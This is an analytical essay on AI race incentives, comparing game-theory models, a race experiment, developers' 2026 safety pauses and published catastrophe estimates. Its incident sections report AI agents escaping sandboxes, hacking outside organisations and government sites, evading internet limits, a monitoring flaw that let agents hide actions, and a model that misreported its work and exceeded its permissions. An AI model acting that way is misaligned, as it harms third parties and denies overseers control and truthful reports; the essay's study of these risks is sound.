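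It seems natural to expect that a large enough catastrophe would frighten developers into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Suppose two developers could each deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss to each developer from a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the one that comes second. Then

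First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them, however large *D* is.

For example, let *V* = 40, π = 0.8, *D* = 200 and *I* = 10, and let the second developer get nothing. Deploying first is worth −18 and coming second is worth −40, so a developer deploys even though it expects a loss. If *D* doubles to 400, the figures become −58 and −80, so going first is still better by 22.

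A developer with no rival would deploy in the original example only if AGI were worth more than 62.5. With a rival, it deploys at anything above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the top of the range to 112.5 and leaves the bottom where it was, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. (Tan's printed condition for the region to exist contains an algebraic slip, but it does exist whenever the second developer gets nothing and a catastrophe is possible.)

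The danger can even make a developer hurry. If it thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first has an extra value of 200 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 20, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This exceeds the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer may be in this position. Two developers could each believe they are the safer one, though at least one would be wrong.

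Tan proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment or having them share the prize. In the original example, the region disappears if the second developer gets about 44% of the value. As Tan recognises, liability is harder to enforce after a catastrophe that leaves no courts, so it would have to deter developers beforehand.

### Why the models disagree about danger

Enough danger stops all-out racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but no level of danger does in Tan's. In Tan's model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of a developer's decision only because that decision doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. If one developer holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system.

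A small change to how Armstrong's model scores a disaster can greatly change the risk. If a disaster scores −*L* instead of 0, everyone still shares the loss, but a team can overtake only by cutting its own safety, which makes the disaster more likely. The leader's equilibrium safety level becomes Δ(1 + *L*)/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the race is safer when a disaster would be worse. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, raising *L* from 0 to 1 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%.

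Tan's comparison also leaves out the possibility that both developers wait. In the example above, suppose waiting would raise the probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.95. The first developer would then get 18 instead of −18, and the second −10 instead of −40, so each would have a reason to wait if it could trust the other to wait too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can both wait because each sees what the other is doing and can start racing again at any time.

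Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a similar argument, using a model in which cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while the "suicide region" applies once the rival is already accelerating. That distinction is fair if the rival is about to deploy, but less convincing if the rival is months away from deploying and would stop if the leader did.

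The models also differ on what an accident would change. Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten everyone, will fail to slow the race because the winner still takes nearly everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could persuade both companies that the hazard is above one of the cutoffs. In all these models, developers act on how large they believe the hazard is, and that belief may be far from the truth. A company that thinks the hazard is below the lower cutoff won't hold back, even if the true hazard is well above the upper one.

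Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the present, when companies release models every few months and watch each other closely. Tan's would fit better near the end of a race, if one deployment could decide the winner. Self-interest might therefore give companies reason to pace themselves for years, but not in the last few weeks, when the danger is greatest.

### What people did in a simulated race

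In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

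The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice would carry only a 10% chance of a setback and would raise expected earnings to about 99 units. But if both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect to earn only about 7 units.

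Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that people would be more careful at 90%. In a 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation). People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict Unsafe choices, although the researchers had expected it to.

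The clearest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a model that treats each influence separately, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its most detailed model lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round, and gives these results:

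| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe for each further step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | × 1.34 |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | × 0.84 |
| Both chose Unsafe | × 0.81 |

Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but only if they had just chosen Safe. The effect after two Safe choices is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out players' first-round choices. In the simpler model, players chose Unsafe slightly *less* often the further behind they were, though that could also be chance.

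One difficulty is that players' positions weren't random. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders would include more people who were inclined to choose it anyway. A better test would put randomly chosen players a step or two behind at the start.

An experiment like this can show how people respond to a particular set of incentives, and in this one many participants copied a rival's unsafe choice. Copying can spread unsafe behaviour, but it also makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company holds back because it expects its rival to retaliate. The participants couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement, which companies might do if the law let them.

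The experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely, because Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk and gave everyone a rival and the same prize to win. A direct test would have some participants develop without a rival, or would give the loser a share of the prize, as Tan proposes. Even then, the results might not apply to AI developers, because a person playing for £2 over twenty minutes has no safety staff who might resign, no regulator and no reputation to lose.

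The players also risked only their own earnings, while in all the models above one developer's disaster harms the others too. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin someone else, or less careful if they reason, as Tan's developers do, that the other player will probably cause the disaster anyway.

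## What developers and governments did when safety cost them time

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most important work for safety reasons. Both had earlier weakened their promises about when they would stop work. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, and the record covers only a few eventful months. This record is still better evidence than a game played for £2, because the companies had real customers, investors and rivals to consider.

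### Promises with exceptions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. A revision in April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

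The clause is defensible because if a careless rival has already publicly released a model that can plan cyberattacks, restricting access to a similar one protects fewer people. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standard to that of its least careful competitor, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold while it is losing customers. If two developers had such a clause, each could cite the other's latest release to justify lowering its own safeguards.

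Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It could still choose to pause, and nine months later it delayed a model. But a pledge is useful mainly to people who can't see a company's intentions, such as rivals deciding whether to hold back, and they now know that a developer can withdraw one.

More direct evidence of hurry comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient, partly automated testing. Automation can save time on tests that staff already know how to run, but it helps less with looking for problems nobody has thought of.

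In 2026, AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at four developers. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a case in August. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. None of this is clear evidence of rushing. Business Standard explains that OpenAI, for example, had deliberately tested its agents with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure their hacking ability. But similar failures at four companies suggest either that all four were in a hurry or that none yet knew how to contain such agents,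 and more time to prepare would have helped in both cases.

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also compromised its own research systems. It temporarily shut down a service it needed for training, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Laboratories use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, to teach models to act as agents.

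A second problem appeared on 7 August. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, its next model, might have reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. From then on, staff could run Astra only in more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

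OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

Only part of the cost is public. Experts estimated that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost $4–15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). $15 million is about an hour's spending under the $500 billion plan that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. A continuing safety tax may matter more because, unlike a pause, it has no end date. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing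 power those models need to run.

OpenAI has also published what happened to the chips that Astra could no longer use. In the week after 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The amount that went to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. If *A* is the Astra-class share before the cut, then

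0.172 × (1 − *A*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

which gives *A* ≈ 0.25. The total therefore fell by only 0.15 × 0.592 × 0.25, or about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that its staff had found other work for the chips. The shutdown in July had a larger effect. Computing power for reinforcement learning dropped sharply after it, and most of the Astra-class work that continued until 6 August tested the new safeguards. Restricting one model evidently slows work on that model much more than it slows the company.

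OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its warning and two days after it confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports improvements over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Some of the improvement came from alignment projects that had begun long before August.

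But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in one set of simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the new model, Astra, was more likely than the older Sol to attack a software supply chain without authorisation. After four weeks of extra work, it was still unclear whether Astra was safer than Sol.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet, which the company's safety case had assumed it couldn't do. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for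 its most capable models.

OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape of 20 September, but the first news reports suggested a different cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, according to the statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it didn't disclose this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought training of its best models was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold back only if they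 soon notice when a rival restarts, so a pause that ends in private gives rivals little reason to pause as well.

Before it restarted, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws and several ways out, which the company says it closed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI relied on its own judgement in deciding to restart.

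Three days before the restart, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped. It had planned to put Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new version was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to Mint, the model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and making it better at staying within limits.

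The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But the developer also had a commercial reason, because customers who delegate long tasks don't want an agent that misreports its work. The decision would have been harder if users had been happy with the model and the danger had been only to other people.

### Anthropic's six weeks

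Anthropic had already paused some of its training environments when Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which began only after something had gone wrong.

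Anthropic also gave up some of its researchers' time. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, had already moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following them. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

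A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have done some of this anyway, since the clusters also protect Anthropic's models and trade secrets from theft. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Amodei expects them to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. He announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company already had its investors' money.

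Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses each new model for capability research. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make them 10% faster, they lose 14 − 14/1.1 days of progress, a little over one day. If it would double their speed, they lose a week. The rule will slow research much more when AI starts to improve itself quickly, which is when Anthropic will be most tempted to drop the rule.

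### What their rivals did

Other developers copied the disclosures more readily than the delays. After OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records, and Meta and Google eventually disclosed incidents too. In September, OpenAI agreed to accept outside evaluators, as Amodei had proposed, but a company can disclose incidents and accept evaluators without stopping training.

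In August, OpenAI said that the whole field would need shared standards but that it would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* includes the statement, along with one reader's point that the company was pausing only some of its training, and only for two weeks. Anthropic also paused some of its environments but still finished its three internal models by October, and Chinese developers kept publishing their models. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but the headline isn't evidence of how fast Meta was moving.

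OpenAI's response in November followed the same pattern. UA.News reports that Altman and Brockman proposed limits, but it doesn't mention OpenAI matching Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore gained the industry no extra time, unless others slowed down without announcing it.

### What governments required

The companies were under little legal pressure to wait. A company can comply with the White House's voluntary accord of September at full speed.

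In the same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not slow its companies by "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it was "leading China by a lot", Condon reports. OpenAI had just warned federal agencies about what its agents had done on their websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission replied that the agents had obtained no private information, and the Department of Education that it had found no evidence of any effect on its systems. People who hope that accidents will change governments' minds can fairly answer that these accidents were too mild to test whether they will.

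California and the European Union have binding AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to get approval or wait a fixed time before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, and it lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model. A company could lose the European market if its model were recalled, but the Act sets no minimum time between training a model and using it.

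In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News. Amodei now says federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed. For now, developers decide almost entirely for themselves how long to hold a model before releasing it.

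### Did the pauses cost much?

Whether a delay is long depends on the developer's lead. The table uses a gap of three months between American laboratories and a lead of nine months over Chinese models, in line with Amodei's figures. It also uses 20 July, the earliest likely date, as the day OpenAI's largest run stopped.

| What stopped | For how long | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
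|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its newest models, summer | 14 days | 15% | 5% |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, until 28 August | Up to 39 days | Up to 43% | Up to 14% |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use, September | 11 days | 12% | 4% |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November | At least 42 days | At least 46% | At least 15% |
| Anthropic's capability research with each new model | 14 days | 15% | 5% |

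GPT-6.1 Astra isn't in the table because OpenAI cancelled its October release without setting a new date.

These are large sacrifices if each day of pausing shortens a developer's lead by a day. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, about a third of the time between 20 July and 1 October. Anthropic put at risk nearly half of a three-month lead, even though it had had no accident and had new shareholders to answer to. On this reading, competition is fierce but still lets a developer stop for weeks when it thinks it should, and Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer is less constrained than he feared.

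The other reading is that the companies gave up time but much less progress. In August, OpenAI moved most of Astra's computing power to other models. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its engineers are doing security work that the company would have needed eventually. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, and it risked lawsuits and angry customers if it carried on and lost control again. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its announcement. Each company also chose what to stop, for how long, and what evidence it would need to restart. None of the completed pauses was long enough to use up even a three-month lead.

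The second reading fits OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's delay. A company that cared only about its profits might well have stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It would also have had reasons to improve its security, but it could have done much of that work without delaying pretraining.

A forecaster can allow for this doubt. Ana, the invented forecaster from the start, gave rushed development 80% and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if development is rushed and 5% if it is careful. Suppose she thinks that pauses like these are twice as likely in a world that is heading for careful development. By Bayes' rule, her probability of a rush becomes

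0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) ≈ 67%

and her overall risk falls from 25% to about 22%. If she thinks that rushed developers would take short pauses almost as often, so that the ratio is only 1.2, the probability of a rush is 77% and the risk about 24%. The withdrawn pledge and OpenAI's clause about rivals would push both figures back up.

The record can't change her view much further because it contains no case in which a developer thought that safety needed more time than its lead over competitors allowed. OpenAI's repairs took days or weeks. The fictional company OpenBrain faces such a case in *AI 2027*, and Anthropic could face a milder one in January if its safeguards aren't ready and its competitors are about to release something better.

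## Published probabilities under rushed and under careful development

Many people who work on AI have published a figure they call their p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this is shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and nobody has a scientific way to calculate it. Most published guesses don't state what the guesser assumed about companies and governments. The fullest exceptions come from members of the AI Futures Project, who have estimated the risk separately for a world that follows Plan A and for several worlds that don't.

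### With Plan A and without it

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would still leave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to the summary of his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Under current race conditions, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not. The summary also repeats his team's estimate of a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

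These figures almost fill in the formula. The missing one is the probability of catastrophe without Plan A, because "more likely than not" means only that it is above 50%. Suppose it is 60%, and the chance of Plan A is 10%. The total risk is then

0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 55.5%

If Plan A were as likely as not, the total would be

0.50 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 37.5%

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
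| Chance of Plan A | 10% | Assumed, but within the team's range of 5–20% |
| Chance of Plan A in the second calculation | 50% | Assumed, and far above the team's range |
| Risk of catastrophe with Plan A | 15% | Kokotajlo |
| Risk of catastrophe without Plan A | 60% | Assumed; Kokotajlo's words imply only that it exceeds 50% |

Varying the chance of an agreement within the team's own range makes much less difference. The total is about 58% if Plan A has a 5% chance and 51% if it has a 20% chance. Someone who accepts the other inputs would have to expect a large political change to become much more optimistic.

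Kokotajlo is better known for a figure of 70%, which a podcast put in the title of an interview with him. The Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL points out that he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, which could include extinction but might not. If his total is 70% and the other inputs stay the same, the risk without Plan A must be (0.70 − 0.015) ÷ 0.90, or about 76%, so the assumed 60% is probably lower than his own estimate.

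The calculation isn't quite valid, because the formula requires both figures to refer to the same event, and the 15% is for total catastrophe while "more likely than not" is for loss of control. It also treats everything except Plan A as one set of conditions, though an all-out race is very different from a company pausing for two months.

### Between a treaty and a race

Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, has estimated the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under each of five courses that the United States could take from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces the estimates from a supplement to the scenario. The table converts them into chances of a takeover. "Takeoff" here means the period from AI that can fully automate coding to AI capable of taking over. The third column gives the range of five of the authors' estimates of how likely each course is.

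| Course | Length of takeoff | Chance it happens | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 3–15% | 28% | 42% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's projects and use the longer lead for safety | 2–3 years | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Plan C+: buy time with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 8–25% | 55% | 25% |
| Plan C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 10–20% | 60% | 20% |
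| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25–50% | 75% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other four. The range for Plan A is a little lower than the interview's, perhaps because the interview's range also covers similar agreements. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of Plan A's chances by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

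If the probability of each course is taken as the middle of its range, the five add up to about 90%, and the average risk of takeover across them is 61%. Leaving out Plan A raises the average to 65%. The assumed 60% is therefore a reasonable summary of the alternatives, at least by Lifland's estimates. This is only a rough check, since it combines five people's views on politics with one person's views on risk.

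The estimated risk depends about as much on which outcome is counted as on which plan is followed. Under Plan A, Lifland gives a 28% chance of an AI takeover and a 58% chance of missing a great future. The 30-point difference must come from futures in which people keep AI under control but the outcome is still disappointing, for example because a president or chief executive uses it to become a dictator. A reader could truthfully quote 15%, 28% or 58% as the AI Futures Project's estimate of the risk under Plan A.

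Kokotajlo's 15% is also surprisingly low. Hamamoto reports that the individual authors give Plan A a 70–81% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so even the most optimistic of them puts the risk of takeover at 19%. Kokotajlo's figure is for total catastrophe, which ought to include other disasters as well. He may think people could survive some takeovers tolerably well, or he may have been picturing a Plan A that governments carry out competently.

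He thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the first years, while they are still learning. He thinks the next most likely is that the agreement breaks down. These estimates therefore describe the risk if Plan A begins, including the risk from futures where careful development doesn't last.

Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also disagree about how much a smaller slowdown would achieve. If companies race at nearly full speed, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a takeover at 90% and Greenblatt puts it at 45%. If the leading company gives up part of its lead, their estimates fall to roughly 70% and about 20%. The smaller slowdown would therefore reduce the risk by less than a quarter on Kokotajlo's estimates and by more than half on Greenblatt's. This gives Kokotajlo more reason to spend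 his time on a treaty, and Greenblatt more reason to spend his on the leading company's safety staff.

Taking this subtraction much further would be a mistake, because Greenblatt probably answered the two questions with different assumptions about how well people would carry out each plan. His 20% for a company's pause is close to the 19% that the most optimistic author gives for Plan A, and he presumably doesn't believe that six years of international caution would lower the risk by only a percentage point or less.

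Conditional estimates can also show when it is worth holding out for a treaty. Suppose the US could introduce domestic regulation now, with Lifland's 55% risk, or put it off while negotiating for Plan A. Let *p* be the chance that the negotiations succeed. If failure led to an all-out race, holding out would carry less risk only if

28*p* + 75(1 − *p*) < 55, or *p* > 43%

If the leading company would still give up part of its lead after the talks failed, *p* would need to be only 16%. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. Domestic regulation would already be in place if the talks failed, so negotiating would add no risk in this calculation.

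A 2024 LessWrong post by niplav, *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, found a similar threshold by simulation. Racing came out better than not racing, which surprised the writer, but campaigning for an international project was better still if the campaign had at least a 20% chance of success. Commenters disputed the inputs with good reason, since changing one assumption about what follows a failure in the calculation above moves the threshold from 16% to 43%.

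### A ban as one way to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. Science may stall before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Humanity may ban the research that would give AI that power. Powerful AI may have goals that stop it from destroying people. Or people may be able to detect and disable every system that would destroy them.

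Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Let *t* be the chance of a technical stall, *b* the chance of a ban, *a* the chance that AI's goals protect people and *o* the chance that oversight does, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of values to show how much the result varies, but they don't present any of them as their own forecast. The last column shows each result with the chance of a ban set to 60% and the other values unchanged.

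| Imagined forecaster | Stall | Ban | AI's goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction | With a 60% chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 27.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 29.2% |

(For a further forecaster who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper prints a range of roughly 24–81%. The lower end should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.)

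Raising the chance of a ban reduces the pessimist's estimate of the risk most, partly because the pessimist starts with the lowest chance of a ban and partly because they also give the other survival stories low chances. A strong optimist who gives each of the four stories a 90% chance gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, so a likelier ban would barely reduce it. Cappelen and colleagues reject that view and think the risk is probably at least 5%. They argue that even someone who gives a stall or a ban a combined 80% chance must give the other two stories at least 75% between them to get below 5%. This argument won't persuade a reader who already gives a stall or a ban a 95% chance.

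In this model a successful ban leaves no risk, because a ban counts as successful only if it holds for thousands of years. Plan A wouldn't count, since it ends with superintelligence. A temporary slowdown should instead be modeled as an improvement in *a* and *o*. If a slowdown raised the alignment fan's *a* from 50% to 70% and *o* from 40% to 50%, the risk would be 13.5%, compared with 27% with neither a slowdown nor a ban. A 60% chance of a slowdown would then give a total risk of 18.9%, compared with 10.8% for a 60% chance of a permanent ban.

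The definition of destruction also differs. Cappelen and colleagues include near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but exclude one in which AI holds political power and people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Lifland would presumably count the excluded future as a takeover.

Cappelen and colleagues also see a conflict between two of the stories. In their example, someone builds a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety device stops it, so nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, there might have been a ban. They conclude that safety work that prevents accidents can have a hidden drawback, although they don't claim that people should let accidents happen.

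Accident prevention that raised the alignment fan's estimated chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50% would do more harm than good only if it also cut the chance of a ban from 20% to below 4%. For the ban fan, raising the chance of successful oversight from 10% to 20% would do more harm than good if the chance of a ban fell from 30% to below about 21%. The argument is therefore serious for people who expect a ban to save them, but fairly weak for those who expect alignment or oversight to do so.

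### What older estimates assumed

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, and one in six for all the risks in the book together. He was unusually clear that he expected people to take the dangers more seriously as they grew, and had reduced his estimates to allow for that. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity would probably remove before pulling the trigger. This implies a total risk of about one in three under business as usual.

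Ord expected humanity's response to halve the total risk. His estimate of one in ten for AI already accounts for that response, so quoting it as the risk if nobody acts misreads him. He gave no separate figure for AI under business as usual, and doubling the one in ten would be a guess.

Ajeya Cotra made the opposite choice in a 2022 essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. She assumed that companies would be "racing forward", meaning that they would try to train the most powerful systems they could and would not stop before those systems could defeat humanity. She also assumed that they would use only fairly obvious safety measures. Her conclusion therefore belongs in the formula as P(catastrophe | rushed). Quoting it as her overall forecast leaves out the chance that companies stop or take more care over safety.

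Cotra and Ord therefore don't contradict each other, even though Cotra thought catastrophe likely and Ord gave it one chance in ten. A reader who expects companies to be more careful than Cotra assumed could accept her whole argument and still agree with Ord.

Paul Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, gave separate probabilities for different outcomes. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one. He added a 9% chance that most people would die from other causes, such as a more destructive war, soon after powerful AI arrives, which brought the total chance of most people dying to 20%. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He warned readers to treat these figures as having half a significant digit.

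Christiano assumed that somebody builds powerful AI, but he didn't give separate figures for hurried and slow development. His p(doom) could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which event counts as doom.

### Estimates that state no condition

The most widely quoted survey figures come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years. A minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 14.4%. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to assume either a race or an agreement.

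People often drop details when they repeat such numbers. Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe*, for instance, gives 5% and 14.4% as the risk of extinction by 2100, which leaves out disempowerment and sets the deadline more than twenty years too early. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median answer was 10%. That is twice the median for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one.

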